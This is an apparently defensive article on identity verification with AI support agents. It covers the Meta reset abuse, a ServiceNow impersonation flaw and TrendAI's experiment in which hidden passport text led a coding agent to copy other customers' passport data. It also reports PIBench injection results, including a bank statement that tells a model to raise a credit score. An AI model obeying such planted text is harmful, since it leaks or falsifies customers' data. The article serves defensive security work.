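That blog is also the only source for an unconfirmed claim, repeated by The Decoder, that the attackers generated a selfie video from the victim's public photographs when Meta asked for one. Forged faces do defeat some identity checks, but Meta's letter doesn't mention a selfie check on this route, and the flaw it describes would have made a forged video unnecessary.

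### Prompt injection, a broken check or too much power

A customer who has lost access to an old mailbox would make the same request as a thief, so even a model immune to prompt injection would have forwarded both requests, and the recovery system would have sent both links. The Decoder called the attack a prompt injection, as did experts who spoke to Reuters in the Khaleej Times report, but that diagnosis explains little about this case. A company that accepted it would train the model harder and filter its input, and the thief could still have asked politely for a link.

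Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". In its letter, Meta wrote that the tool had worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate code path. If so, the company can prevent a recurrence with ordinary software work, by repairing the comparison and adding an automated test that submits an address from outside the account and checks that it is refused.

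Meta has a commercial interest in clearing its agent, but its explanation fits the reported facts better than prompt injection does. The explanation defends the agent but not the whole service, because Meta built both the agent and the check as parts of that service and let the agent start a reset on a route where the check did not work.

Brian Westnedge of Red Sift, who criticized Meta's access controls, called the incident "a foundational architecture failure". He argues that if Meta repairs only the one comparison, another single bug could cause the same result. He says the company should also limit what the agent can trigger and put a second, independent control behind each privileged action. The Decoder diagnoses the problem differently but recommends much the same remedy, a confirmation sent to the original email address or to a device the customer has already verified.

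Meta and Westnedge could both be right. A bug sent reset links to the wrong addresses, and no other control caught the mistake for six weeks. Meta has not published the agent's instructions, so outsiders cannot rule out that clever wording helped some attackers. But a working address check would have stopped the resets even if the model had obeyed every request.

The accounts of the attack also differ in a way that affects the fix. Meta describes a reset link going to an address that was not on the account, while SecurityWeek and 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* report that the attackers asked the agent to link a new address to the account. If an agent can add an address and the system trusts it immediately, a later check against the addresses on file will succeed because the attacker's address is now one of them. The company therefore has to protect changes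 to contact details at least as strictly as the use of those details.

Taking the power away from the agent altogether could make it harder for people to recover hacked accounts. Meta told the New York Times that its support agents had increased the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year. Many of those people presumably had no other help. Victims of the attack told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. According to the internal documents, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other support products running.

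### An email address as proof at ServiceNow

The same check was missing from ServiceNow's software, which large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Employees can talk to its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from outside programs such as Slack. A flaw, listed as CVE-2025-12420 in the public register of software vulnerabilities, let a stranger use that connection to act as any user whose email address they knew, without having to persuade anyone.

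Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found the ServiceNow flaw, and his account describes two checks that should have stopped an attacker. First, an outside program had to present a secret, which works like a password, before ServiceNow would accept its messages. But ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer for its new AI agent connections, so anyone who learned it could use it everywhere. Second, ServiceNow had to match the person behind the message to an account, but it asked only for an email address. MFA and single sign-on protected the normal login page, but messages sent through the chatbot connection bypassed them.

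Costello considered this by itself a fairly small risk, since an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. AI agents made it serious. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table, and in his test Costello used it to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer from the same unverified conversation, so the attacker could approve their own request. Such a question guards against mistakes, but to guard against an impostor it has to reach the account holder through a channel that the impostor does not control.

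In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, ServiceNow says that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install an update themselves. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

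Costello warns that connections that companies built themselves may have the same weakness. He advises requiring MFA whenever an outside identity is linked to an account, and adds that changing the setting is not enough because the script behind it must also carry out the MFA check. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, so its claim that this was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far deserves some skepticism, but the technical account agrees with ServiceNow's own record.

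Secondary reports tend to confuse CVE-2025-12420 with another AppOmni finding, and CyberScoop covers both in one article. In the other finding, a user with few privileges planted text in a record, and the text steered a more privileged user's agent, which then called on other agents to help. This prompt injection worked even with ServiceNow's own protection against it switched on. ServiceNow treated the behaviour as intended and updated its documentation. CVE-2025-12420 required no prompt injection, because the platform wrongly identified the attacker as an administrator and the agent followed the attacker's instructions. Even a model fully resistant to prompt injection would have followed them.

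### Human help desks

Handing these decisions back to employees would not by itself have closed either gap. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. A lawsuit by the US household products maker Clorox against its IT contractor, Cognizant, alleges a similar failure by human staff.

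Cognizant ran Clorox's service desk from 2013 to 2023. *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its “service desk” vendor*, an Ars Technica report, describes the procedure staff were supposed to follow when a Clorox employee could not log in. They were supposed to send the caller to MyID, a self-service reset tool. If the caller could not use it, they were supposed to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name. After a reset, both the employee and the manager would get an email.

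Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 an intruder phoned Cognizant's help desk and got a password by saying they didn't have one. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the complaint includes three partial transcripts in which staff reset passwords without verifying who was calling. CPO Magazine reports that Clorox is claiming $380 million, including $49 million for direct remediation. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own cybersecurity was inept. No court has yet decided what happened on the calls. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

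If Clorox is right, a procedure existed but the software did not enforce it. An employee could reset the password before asking the verification questions, or without asking them at all. The questions were also weak, because an outsider can often find a manager's name on a professional networking site, and a username is rarely secret. Even an employee who asked both questions could have let the intruder in.

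A human employee takes one call at a time and may become suspicious when five callers in one morning all say they have lost their phones. An agent with a faulty check makes the same mistake for everyone who asks, which helps explain how attackers could reset thousands of Instagram passwords. However, a software fix takes effect everywhere at once, while a company has to train each new employee. Employees and agents should use the same reset function, with the identity check built into it, so that neither can reset a password for an unverified person.

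When an AI agent passes a case to an employee, the employee may assume that the agent has confirmed who the customer is. The employee's screen should show which check the customer passed and when, or state that they have passed none.

### What an email, a phone call or a correct answer proves

An agent usually receives some sign of identity with the request, such as the sender's address on an email, the number on an incoming call, or an answer to a security question. Intigriti reports that support systems have accepted all three as proof of identity, although none of them proves who is asking.

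Passing email authentication is good evidence that a message came through a mail system the domain's owner authorised, but it does not show who sent the message. The SPF standard checks whether the sending server has permission to send for a domain, and DKIM checks whether the domain has signed the message. DMARC requires the domain that passed one of those checks to match the domain in the visible sender line. A thief who sends a message from a customer's stolen mailbox will pass these checks, and a stolen mailbox is a common starting point for taking over other accounts.

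The number on an incoming call is weaker evidence of identity, because a caller can often display a number that isn't theirs. US phone companies now sign many calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. At its highest level, the signature means the company knows its customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Calls that cross older networks may lose the signature, and even a valid signature doesn't show who is holding the phone. A criminal who persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card can make genuine calls from that number.

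Security questions test knowledge that other people can also have. A mother's maiden name or a postcode may be in public records, and data breaches have exposed many other answers. Short numerical answers are also easier to guess, since there are only 10,000 possible four-digit numbers.

| What the company receives | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An email that passes authentication | The sender's domain authorised the message | Whether the account holder wrote it |
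| A call with a signed number | The phone company vouches for the number | Who is speaking, and whether they took the number over |
| A correct answer to a security question | The person knows the answer | How they learned it |
| A connection from the customer's usual city | Where the connection appears to come from | Where the person is, since they can choose another location |
| A one-time code sent to a contact on file | The person can read messages to that contact now | Whether they stole the mailbox or phone, or tricked the customer into passing on the code |
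| A passkey | The person has the customer's device or passkey account and can unlock it | Very little for ordinary purposes |

The first four are still worth collecting. An agent can use them to find the right account, and code can request more evidence if they don't match. For example, an agent that receives an email about order 5521 may reply with general information about returns, but it should not reveal or change the delivery address until the customer has completed a check in one of the last two rows.

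### A procedure for a sensitive change

A change is sensitive if it could help someone take the account or its money: a new email address, phone number or password, a new bank account for payouts, or switching off 2FA. Suppose customer 1204551 of the fictional payments company tells the agent in chat that she has a new email address. The agent can understand her request, explain what will happen and start the process, but ordinary code outside the model carries out the remaining steps.

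1. **Verify in code.** The agent calls a tool that opens a change request. The code takes the customer number from her signed-in session and ignores any number that appears in the conversation. It then asks her to prove her identity again, since somebody else may have picked up her unlocked phone.
2. **Send codes only to contacts already on file.** The tool has no field for a destination, so neither the customer nor the model can supply one. She types the code into a form and the application checks it. The model never sees the code and cannot decide that a wrong one is close enough.
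3. **Tie the approval to one change.** The code approves this new address on this account for a few minutes. An approval for a new address can't be used for a refund.
4. **Notify the old contacts.** The company writes to every address and number that was on file before the request, and includes a way to cancel that works without logging in.
5. **Delay the change.** The new address takes effect after a waiting period, perhaps 72 hours so that it covers a weekend. Until then it cannot receive reset links, and the company holds large payments.
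6. **Count attempts per account.** Wrong codes and wrong answers add to one total for customer 1204551, whether they come by chat, email, phone or app.

Sending the reset link only to an address on file would have stopped the Instagram resets. The notice and the delay are backups in case that check fails. They work best together, because a warning is of limited use if the change goes through before the customer can act on it. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee who lost control of her Instagram accounts, said she received several reset requests before someone changed her password, according to Khaleej Times.

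A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the payments company allows five guesses per conversation and resets the count in each new one, an attacker can use software to open 20,000 conversations and make 100,000 guesses. With a fresh code each time, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting one right. A limit of ten guesses for the whole account reduces that chance to one in 100,000. The company should track guesses by its internal customer number, because a customer's email address can be written in more than one way.

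A shared limit on attempts lets a malicious stranger use them all up and block the real customer. The company can reduce the harm by locking only the recovery route and leaving the normal login open. It should also make protective steps easier than dangerous ones. An agent can safely freeze payments or log out all devices on fairly weak evidence, since the worst result is a nuisance that the customer can reverse. This also weakens the main objection to the delay, that people whose accounts have just been stolen need immediate help. They need the thief stopped right away, but they can usually wait longer to change the email address on the account.

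The contact details on file are not always trustworthy either, because a thief may have recently changed them. The company should therefore keep the previous details for a time after a change, send notices there too, and let the customer use them to dispute the change.

### NIST's rules for recovery

The procedure broadly agrees with SP 800-63B-4 (2025), the authentication volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes these rules for US federal services, and many private companies use them as a benchmark. They recognise four ways to recover an account:

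- a recovery code that the customer saved when they signed up
- a code that the company sends to a contact it has already validated
- help from a person whom the customer named in advance
- a repeat of the original identity proofing

An address that a stranger types into a chat fits none of these categories. NIST also requires codes to expire within 24 hours if sent by email and within 10 minutes if sent by text message or phone call.

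Recovery requirements are stricter for accounts with stronger logins. For an account that supports two-factor login, NIST asks for two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an authenticator the customer still has, or a repeat of identity proofing. This prevents an easy recovery process from weakening a strong login. A company that lets an agent switch off two-factor login after sending a single email code would not meet this standard.

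NIST requires the company to notify the customer of every recovery and does not accept security questions as an authenticator. Its general limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts is higher than the ten suggested above, and would give an attacker a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. That risk may be acceptable for a single account, but an attacker who makes 100 guesses on each of 2 million customers' accounts would expect to get into about 200. The payments company should use the lower limit and watch for failed attempts rising across many accounts at once.

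If a customer has lost access to both their phone and email and never saved a recovery code, neither an AI agent nor an employee can establish who they are by asking questions, unless the company verified their identity at signup and can repeat that check. The company can prepare by prompting customers to save a code or add a second contact while they can still log in. For those who did neither, it has to choose between refusing some honest people and accepting evidence that a thief could also produce. It should make that choice in advance, in a written rule, rather than leave it to a model during a conversation with someone who sounds upset.

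## Extracting data from identity documents

A customer who has lost every other way into an account may have to repeat identity proofing, which works only if the company recorded their passport details correctly the first time. That record usually starts as a photograph, from which software has to read the text and identify fields such as the surname and expiry date. When a language model does this, anyone who can add text to the document may be able to influence the model's output.

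### From a photograph to a record

A typical system takes six steps:

1. Capture: the customer photographs the passport's data page, and the app uploads the image.
2. OCR: software turns the image into plain text.
3. Field extraction: fixed rules or a language model pick out the surname, date of birth, document number and other fields.
4. Validation: ordinary code checks each value, for example that the expiry date is a real date in the future.
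5. Database write: the application saves the fields in the customer's record.
6. Customer confirmation: the app shows the customer the saved fields and asks whether they are right.

Text on the passport can become an instruction at the third step. A conventional OCR engine only copies a printed sentence, as it would a surname, but the language model that receives the copied text alongside its own instructions may follow it. *The New KYC Threat Model* (Simonchik, 2026) also places the attack between OCR and the agent. Simonchik leads data science at Incode, which sells identity verification. Some systems give the image directly to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. In those systems, the text can already become an instruction at the second step.

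Hostile text can make a model without tools return a wrong field, while a model with a database credential can do much more harm.

### TrendAI's passport experiment

TrendAI (2026) demonstrated the second case at a security conference in San Francisco on 3–4 March. Its researchers had built a small verification system that followed the usual steps but left out validation. A customer uploaded a passport image through a web page, and an OCR program saved the text in a database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then read the text, extracted the fields and wrote them into a table of customer passports. The web page showed the customer the result to confirm.

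The customer could only upload a document and view their own record, while the agent could read every customer's record and write to any database field. TrendAI considers this privilege gap the root cause, more than the prompt injection itself.

The test passport contained hidden text worded like a routine processing note. The agent followed it, looked up other customers' recent passports and copied their details into the uploader's own record. It put them in the issuing authority field, which would normally hold a short entry such as "Passport Office". The confirmation page then showed the uploader the stolen details. The hidden text did not name any tools, so the agent worked out which ones to call.

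*KYC in the age of LLMs*, a secondary account by Bulatov, wrongly states that the agent sent the data to an external endpoint. TrendAI describes no outside server. A company that relied on Bulatov's version might block outgoing connections, which would not have stopped this leak.

*Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, TrendAI's follow-up article on defences, notes that running the agent in a container doesn't stop such attacks. A container isolates a program from the rest of the computer, but the agent still has the database connection that the company gave it.

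TrendAI then generated 200 different hostile texts and tried each one once on each of 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. This doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, and TrendAI charts the outcomes but states no overall success rate. A single run also can't show that a model resists a particular text, because it may respond differently the next time.

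Like the two ticket systems, the pipeline was a proof of concept, so it isn't evidence of how many banks use this design. TrendAI says how exposed a real system is depends on its permissions and validation. It also warns against using the results to rank models, since the numbers will change with each release.

The experiment gives less support to the claim in TrendAI's conference report that documents can be dangerous even when strict schemas guard the system. A schema defines the fields a program may return and the type of each. Simonchik likewise writes that schema validation does not solve the problem. But TrendAI's schema was part of the agent's prompt, and no code checked the values before the agent saved them. An enforced limit of 60 characters on the issuing authority would have reduced the leak to a few details per upload. Some data would still have leaked, because a nine-character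 passport number fits within that limit and an agent that can write anywhere could use a different field. Simonchik is therefore right that a schema is not enough while the agent keeps its database tools, but schema validation is still worth including.

### Three ways to build the extraction step

A company could give an agent database tools, as in TrendAI's setup. It could instead give a model the text of one document and have it return a list of fields, which ordinary code then checks and saves. Or it could use no language model, only conventional OCR with fixed rules, such as taking whatever follows the label "Surname".

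Bulatov argues for using conventional OCR and keeping language models away from document text entirely. He is the chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells OCR software, but he is right that software that extracts text by fixed rules doesn't follow instructions in the document. It can still save hostile text in an address field, where an AI support agent may read it months later. The raw OCR text poses the same risk, so the company should store it where investigators can see it but AI agents can't.

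Hostile text in an identity document can make a model misreport that document, even if the model has no tools and can't fetch another customer's passport. Suppose a person on a sanctions list uploads a genuine passport with added text that leads the model to return a different surname. The sanctions search then runs on the wrong name and finds nothing. To catch the error, a program that the text cannot steer should also read the name. The company should also start a new model call for each document. If it puts ten passports into one call to save money, text on one of them could affect the other nine records.

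Accuracy is the main argument for using a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven systems extracted the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic US bank cheques. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses a value or returns a wrong one. Conventional OCR with hand-written rules scored 0.395 and never got all four fields right on a cheque. Replacing the rules with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which worked from the OCR text, raised the score to 0.917, but all four fields were right on only 41% of cheques.

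Dates were the hardest field for all the commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones, because it listed everything on the cheque that looked like a date. A passport's data page normally has three dates, so listing them all would cause errors there too. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The study also trained a small open model on about 3,000 of its cheques. The model scored 0.983 on other cheques of the same kind, but 0.593 on 400 unfamiliar, Indian-style cheques. It gave the same 2024 date for all 400, and all its training cheques were dated 2024. The date was well-formed, so a check of the format alone would have accepted it every time.

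*Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (Wang and Shen, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.999 for a vision-language model reading scans of identity cards. Results for the OCR methods depended heavily on the engine. EasyOCR, for example, lost the page layout, which made it hard to match values to labels. The test set was 400 synthetic Chinese documents, so the near-perfect score may not carry over to a worn passport from a country that is rare in the model's training data.

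Cost is a weak reason to prefer any of the designs. Patel and colleagues estimate $0.0015 a document for OCR with rules, $0.003 for OCR with GPT-4.1, and $0.025 for GPT-5 reading the image. A company that checks 100,000 new customers a year would pay about $150, $300 or $2,500. They don't estimate a cost for an agent with database tools, which normally costs more because it calls the model several times per document.

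| Design | Unfamiliar documents | Cost per document | What hostile text can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with database tools | About as good as the model it uses | Several model calls | Read or change whatever the agent's credential allows |
| Model that returns fields to code | Usually workable, with errors that code must catch | About $0.003 with OCR and GPT-4.1 | Falsify the fields of that one document |
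| OCR with fixed rules | Poor unless someone has written rules for that layout | About $0.0015 | Nothing during extraction, but it may steer an agent that reads the record later |

The agent with database tools has the greatest exposure, and these studies give no evidence that the tools help it read documents more accurately. For passports, the other two designs work well together. Fixed rules can read the part of the page that every country prints in the same format, a model without tools can read the rest, and code can compare the results.

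### Checking one passport field by field

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, publishes a specimen that makes a convenient test record. It appears in ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 3* (2021), and belongs to Anna Maria Eriksson, a citizen of the invented country of Utopia. Like every standard passport, it has a visual zone for people and a machine-readable zone (MRZ), which consists of two lines of 44 characters at the bottom of the page. The second line is:

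`L898902C36UTO7408122F1204159ZE184226B<<<<<10`

The second line of the example passport's machine-readable zone begins with the document number, L898902C3, and its check digit, 6. The country code UTO follows, then the birth date 740812 with check digit 2, F for female, and the expiry date 120415 with check digit 9. The line ends with a personal number, filler characters and two more check digits. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Part 4*, covers the layout for passports, and *MRZ Parsing*, a guide for programmers, lists the positions.

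The MRZ may contain only the letters A to Z, the digits 0 to 9 and the filler `<`. Its name field has 39 characters and may not include digits. The specimen meets these rules. The visual zone also allows accents and letters such as Þ, so code that accepted only A to Z there would reject honest customers whose names contain them.

The code should confirm that each date exists, that the birth date comes before the issue date, and that the passport has not expired. The machine-readable zone (MRZ) gives only two digits for the year. A birth year of 74 must mean 1974, but 20 could mean 1920 or 2020, and the visual zone shows which only if the issuing country printed all four digits. When a birth date is partly unknown, the MRZ has filler characters in place of the missing digits, so a rule that requires six digits would reject those customers. Patel and colleagues recommend date checks like these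 over more training data for handling date errors.

The specimen fails the expiry check because it expired on 15 April 2012. It also fails the country check because its country is Utopia, the fictional state ICAO recommends for sample documents. The software should check country codes against ICAO's list, not just count their letters. Germany's code is the single letter D, so a three-letter rule would reject every German passport.

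**Check digits.** To calculate one, the code gives each character a value. Digits keep their own value, letters run from A = 10 to Z = 35, and the filler counts as zero. It multiplies the values by the repeating weights 7, 3 and 1, adds the products, and takes the remainder after dividing by 10. For the document number:

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
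| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 10. This matches the check digit printed after the number. The other four check digits are also correct.

If OCR misreads the first 8 as a B, the total becomes 325, the remainder is 5, and the code detects the mistake. If it misreads the same 8 as an S, the total becomes 376 and the remainder is still 6. An error goes unnoticed whenever the two characters' values differ by a multiple of ten, as they do for S and 8 or G and 6. Didit's *MRZ Explained* notes that check digits detect errors but are not signatures. Anyone can calculate them, so they can't prove that a passport is genuine.

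The code compares the name, document number, dates and personal number in the machine-readable zone (MRZ) with those in the visual zone. It has to allow for legitimate differences. The specimen's personal number has spaces only in the visual zone. In the MRZ, D'ARTAGNAN becomes DARTAGNAN, and the Ñ in CAÑON may become N or NXX. ICAO counts 32 ways to write the Arabic name Mohammed in Latin letters. An employee should therefore look at a name that doesn't match, while a mismatched number or date is a good reason to ask for a new photograph.

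The comparison is strongest when different programs read the two zones, because hostile text can make a single model return the same false surname for both.

TrendAI's attack used the issuing authority field, which is not in the passport's machine-readable zone (MRZ) and so has no check digit and no second copy to compare it with. The code can still confirm that the value occurs in the document's OCR text. This check would have rejected other customers' passport numbers, because they were not printed on the uploader's passport. It would also have rejected the identical date extracted for the 400 Indian-style cheques, except on any cheque that really had that date.

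The code can then remove the known labels and extracted values from the OCR text and check what is left. A few stray characters are normal, but if several unexplained words remain, the code should hold the document for an employee to review and keep its text away from every agent. The code can also do a rough check before a model reads anything by counting the words. The specimen's visual zone has fewer than 100 words, so a data page with 300 is suspicious.

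| Check | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and lengths | Long sentences, web addresses and most database commands in a name or number field | A short phrase in permitted letters |
| Dates and country | Expired passports, published specimens and impossible dates | A false but plausible date |
| Check digits | Most single misread characters and careless alterations | A forgery with recalculated digits, or an 8 misread as an S |
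| Agreement between zones | A change to one zone only, or a model steered into returning a false name | A forgery that changes both zones |
| Value occurs in this document | Other customers' data and values the model invented | A false value that the attacker printed on the page |
| Leftover text | Long hidden messages, if OCR picks them up | Text that resembles an ordinary label or field |

These checks cannot show that a passport is genuine. The document and face checks in the next section address that. The checks here protect the database only if the model cannot bypass them. Once a record passes, code should save it under the customer number from the signed-in session, using a parameterised query.

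The confirmation page should show only validated fields from that one record, and the customer should not be able to edit them. Otherwise, someone could upload another person's genuine passport and then "correct" the name to their own. If the customer reports a mistake, the app can ask for a new photograph, and the code should count those attempts in case someone is trying different texts.

### Payslips, bank statements and utility bills

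Banks and lenders also ask for payslips, bank statements and utility bills to confirm a person's income or address. TrendAI expects its attack to work on payslips and energy bills too, though it tested only passports. These documents are harder to validate because every employer, bank and energy company designs its own. They have no machine-readable zone, and a bank statement can contain hundreds of words that a developer writing the validation code could not predict.

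Fixed rules don't scale well to thousands of layouts, so a company will probably need a model, and the model will make mistakes. Patel and colleagues also tested models on synthetic insurance forms with 36 fields. The best ones, trained on 4,000 such forms, got 92.7% of the fields right, an average of two or three errors per form.

*PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026), the best available test of hostile text in financial documents, tried 53 attacks on 16 models that were assessing loan applications. It comes from researchers at Taktile, a vendor whose product includes the defence they tested. The defence puts tags around everything the lender did not write and tells the model to treat that material as data. The models withstood 93.2% of attacks without the tags and 97.7% with them. Five models withstood every attack even without tags, while the weakest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved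 from 72.7% to 91.8%. The tags caused no false alarms on harmless applications.

Most of the attacks that still worked with tags were in uploaded documents, where the models withstood 96.7% of attacks. This average doesn't describe any particular lender's risk, because the failures were concentrated in Google's models and real attempts are not independent. But tags alone are a poor defence when applicants can keep uploading documents. If each upload had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one through.

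In one PIBench attack, a bank statement contained invisible text claiming that the applicant's credit score of 520 was an error and should be 740. Without tags, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this claim as true and recommended approving the loan. The lender already had the real score from another source, so code should use that score and never let an uploaded document replace it.

PIBench also counts some false evidence as prompt injection. One attack was a forged due-diligence report that contained no instructions for the model, only a good excuse for each of the applicant's problems. A careful employee might have believed it too. Tags meant to stop a model from obeying a document don't help it judge whether the document is true.

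Code can replace some of the missing format checks with arithmetic. Suppose a payslip shows gross pay of £3,200.00, tax of £412.50, national insurance of £181.20, a pension contribution of £160.00 and net pay of £2,446.30. The deductions add up to £753.70, and subtracting them from the gross pay gives the printed net pay. On a bank statement, the opening balance plus payments in and minus payments out should equal the closing balance. These checks detect misread digits and crude edits, but a forger can use a spreadsheet to produce figures that pass them.

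A utility bill usually has to prove only an address, so the model should return just the customer's name, the address, the issue date and the supplier. Code can compare the name and address with the application, reject old bills and accept bills only from suppliers on a list. The system doesn't need to save anything else from the bill.

Companies usually can't reject a bank statement for containing unexpected text, because genuine statements include reference lines typed by payers. A stranger may have written the hostile text, and the customer shouldn't be refused for it. To check a balance, code can remove the description column and give the model only dates and amounts. Confirming a salary requires the descriptions, but the model can be limited to labelling each payment as "salary" or "other", with code adding up the amounts. A hostile reference line could still cause the model to mislabel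 a payment, so an employee should review the payments labelled as salary before the lender relies on the total.

*A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes a KYC system that handles long documents by selecting the relevant pages before a vision-language model extracts the fields. This reduces how much text the model reads, but it does not reliably keep out hostile text, because an attacker can put it on the same page as the figures. The model should therefore have no tools at this step either, and it should return a page number with each figure so that an employee can check it against the original.

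## Deciding whether a document and a face are genuine

A passport that passes every validation check may still be a forgery, and the applicant may not be the person it describes.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar and Ramachandra, 2026) describes an underground service called OnlyFake that sold realistic fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. The survey draws on public reports that vary in detail, so the case is better evidence of a market for such documents than of how many got past a check.

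### What changes when an agent approves an applicant

An examiner who holds a passport can tilt it, feel its raised print and put it under ultraviolet light. A dedicated detector has only an image, but it checks for one thing, such as whether the image shows a printed copy, and returns a score. Testers can measure its error rate by running it on thousands of known examples. An agent usually decides whether to approve based on an image or the results of other checks, without the passport itself or a measured error rate.

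The agent's own model often gives fluent but wrong answers when asked whether a document or face looks genuine, as the tests below show. Dedicated detectors can give better evidence, but the agent can still misuse their results. Suppose an applicant fails a liveness check and says in the chat that her camera is old. A model trained to be helpful may accept the explanation, or decide that an excellent face match makes up for the failure, even though a face match doesn't test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

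Code should therefore enforce the minimum score for each check. The approval tool should run only if the software behind each required check has recorded a pass. The agent may ask for a new photograph or send the case to an employee, but it should not be able to change a score. This also limits the harm from instructions hidden in a document.

An agent that judges one applicant at a time will also miss forgers who reuse a template. Das and colleagues report a study of 20,448 Canadian identity cards in which software grouped similar images. The groups exposed 276 frauds, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. A company needs to compare applications in this way whether or not an AI agent makes the individual decisions.

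### The checks in order

Passports have security features such as holograms, tiny print and ink that reacts to ultraviolet light. A phone photograph loses much of this detail to blur, poor lighting and compression. It can still show moiré, a wavy pattern that suggests the customer photographed a screen instead of a physical passport. A short video of the customer tilting the passport gives more evidence, because a real hologram changes with the angle, unlike a printed picture of one.

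The *Digital Identity Guidelines* volume on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4 (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), requires the app to capture the document live and check that it is physically present. An applicant who uploads a saved file instead avoids both steps.

Most modern passports contain a chip that holds the portrait and the details from the machine-readable zone, with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone reads the chip over the same short-range radio that contactless payments use, and software checks the signature against the country's certificate. The check fails if anyone has changed the name or portrait. A copied chip can also pass this check, so many passports support a second test, in which the chip proves that it holds a secret key that a copier can't read.

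Reading a passport's chip is the strongest document check available to a remote company, because it doesn't depend on how the passport looks. Das and colleagues warn that an attacker can relay signals from a genuine chip elsewhere, and that chip reading doesn't suit many remote services. They also say it needs specialised readers, although many current phones can read the chip through an app, but generally not through a web page. Some honest applicants will have no suitable phone or no chip, and a forger can claim the same, so applicants who skip the chip check need to provide extra evidence.

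Face-matching software compares the selfie with the document's portrait, preferably the digitally signed copy stored in the chip. This stops a thief from using someone else's genuine passport. A match doesn't show that the person is present, since a good photograph of the victim would match too.

A morph can defeat both the chip check and the face match. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a morph as a portrait that blends two people so that face-matching software accepts either of them. A passport office that accepts such a portrait will issue a genuine passport and digitally sign the blended image. The passport office is therefore the best place to stop morphs, and a company checking the passport later would need a separate morph detector.

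A passive liveness check analyses the image for signs of paper, a screen or a mask. An active check requires the person to do something, such as turn their head. NIST recommends combining the two to defend against injected video.

The last group of checks looks for evidence that the images came from a real camera on an unmodified phone. Software can search for a virtual camera, a program that appears to be a camera but supplies images from another source. It can also look for an emulator, which imitates a phone on a computer. Some phones support attestation, in which the hardware provides evidence that the device and the app are genuine.

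### Showing a fake to the camera or replacing the camera

In a presentation attack, someone shows a fake to a real camera, such as a printed passport, a face on a screen or a mask. The camera also records the fake's flaws, such as paper texture or glare, and liveness and document-presence checks look for them.

A video injection attack bypasses the camera, so the false images may lack the usual signs of paper or a screen. The same technique works with a still image of a passport. Temoshok and colleagues conclude that live capture and liveness checks make injection harder, because the false images still have to pass them, but don't cover every case.

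*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes three layers of defence: liveness analysis, detection of virtual cameras, and ordinary IT security. It explains that better face-swapping has weakened liveness analysis, and that no single feature is likely to separate real cameras from virtual ones across so many devices and programs. An attacker can also insert images later in the process without a virtual camera, so the company also has to protect the connection between the app and its server.

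| Attack | Check that addresses it | Check that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A printed or on-screen passport in front of the camera | Document presence, chip | Check digits |
| A generated passport image in place of the camera's | Camera and device checks, analysis of the image, chip | Check digits |
| Someone else's genuine passport | Face matching | Security features, chip |
| A photograph or mask of the victim's face | Liveness | Face matching |
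| A generated video of the victim's face in place of the camera's | Camera and device checks, analysis of the video, with some help from liveness | Face matching |
| A genuine passport with a morphed portrait | Morph detection, preferably when the office issues it | Chip, face matching |

### How well general models spot generated faces

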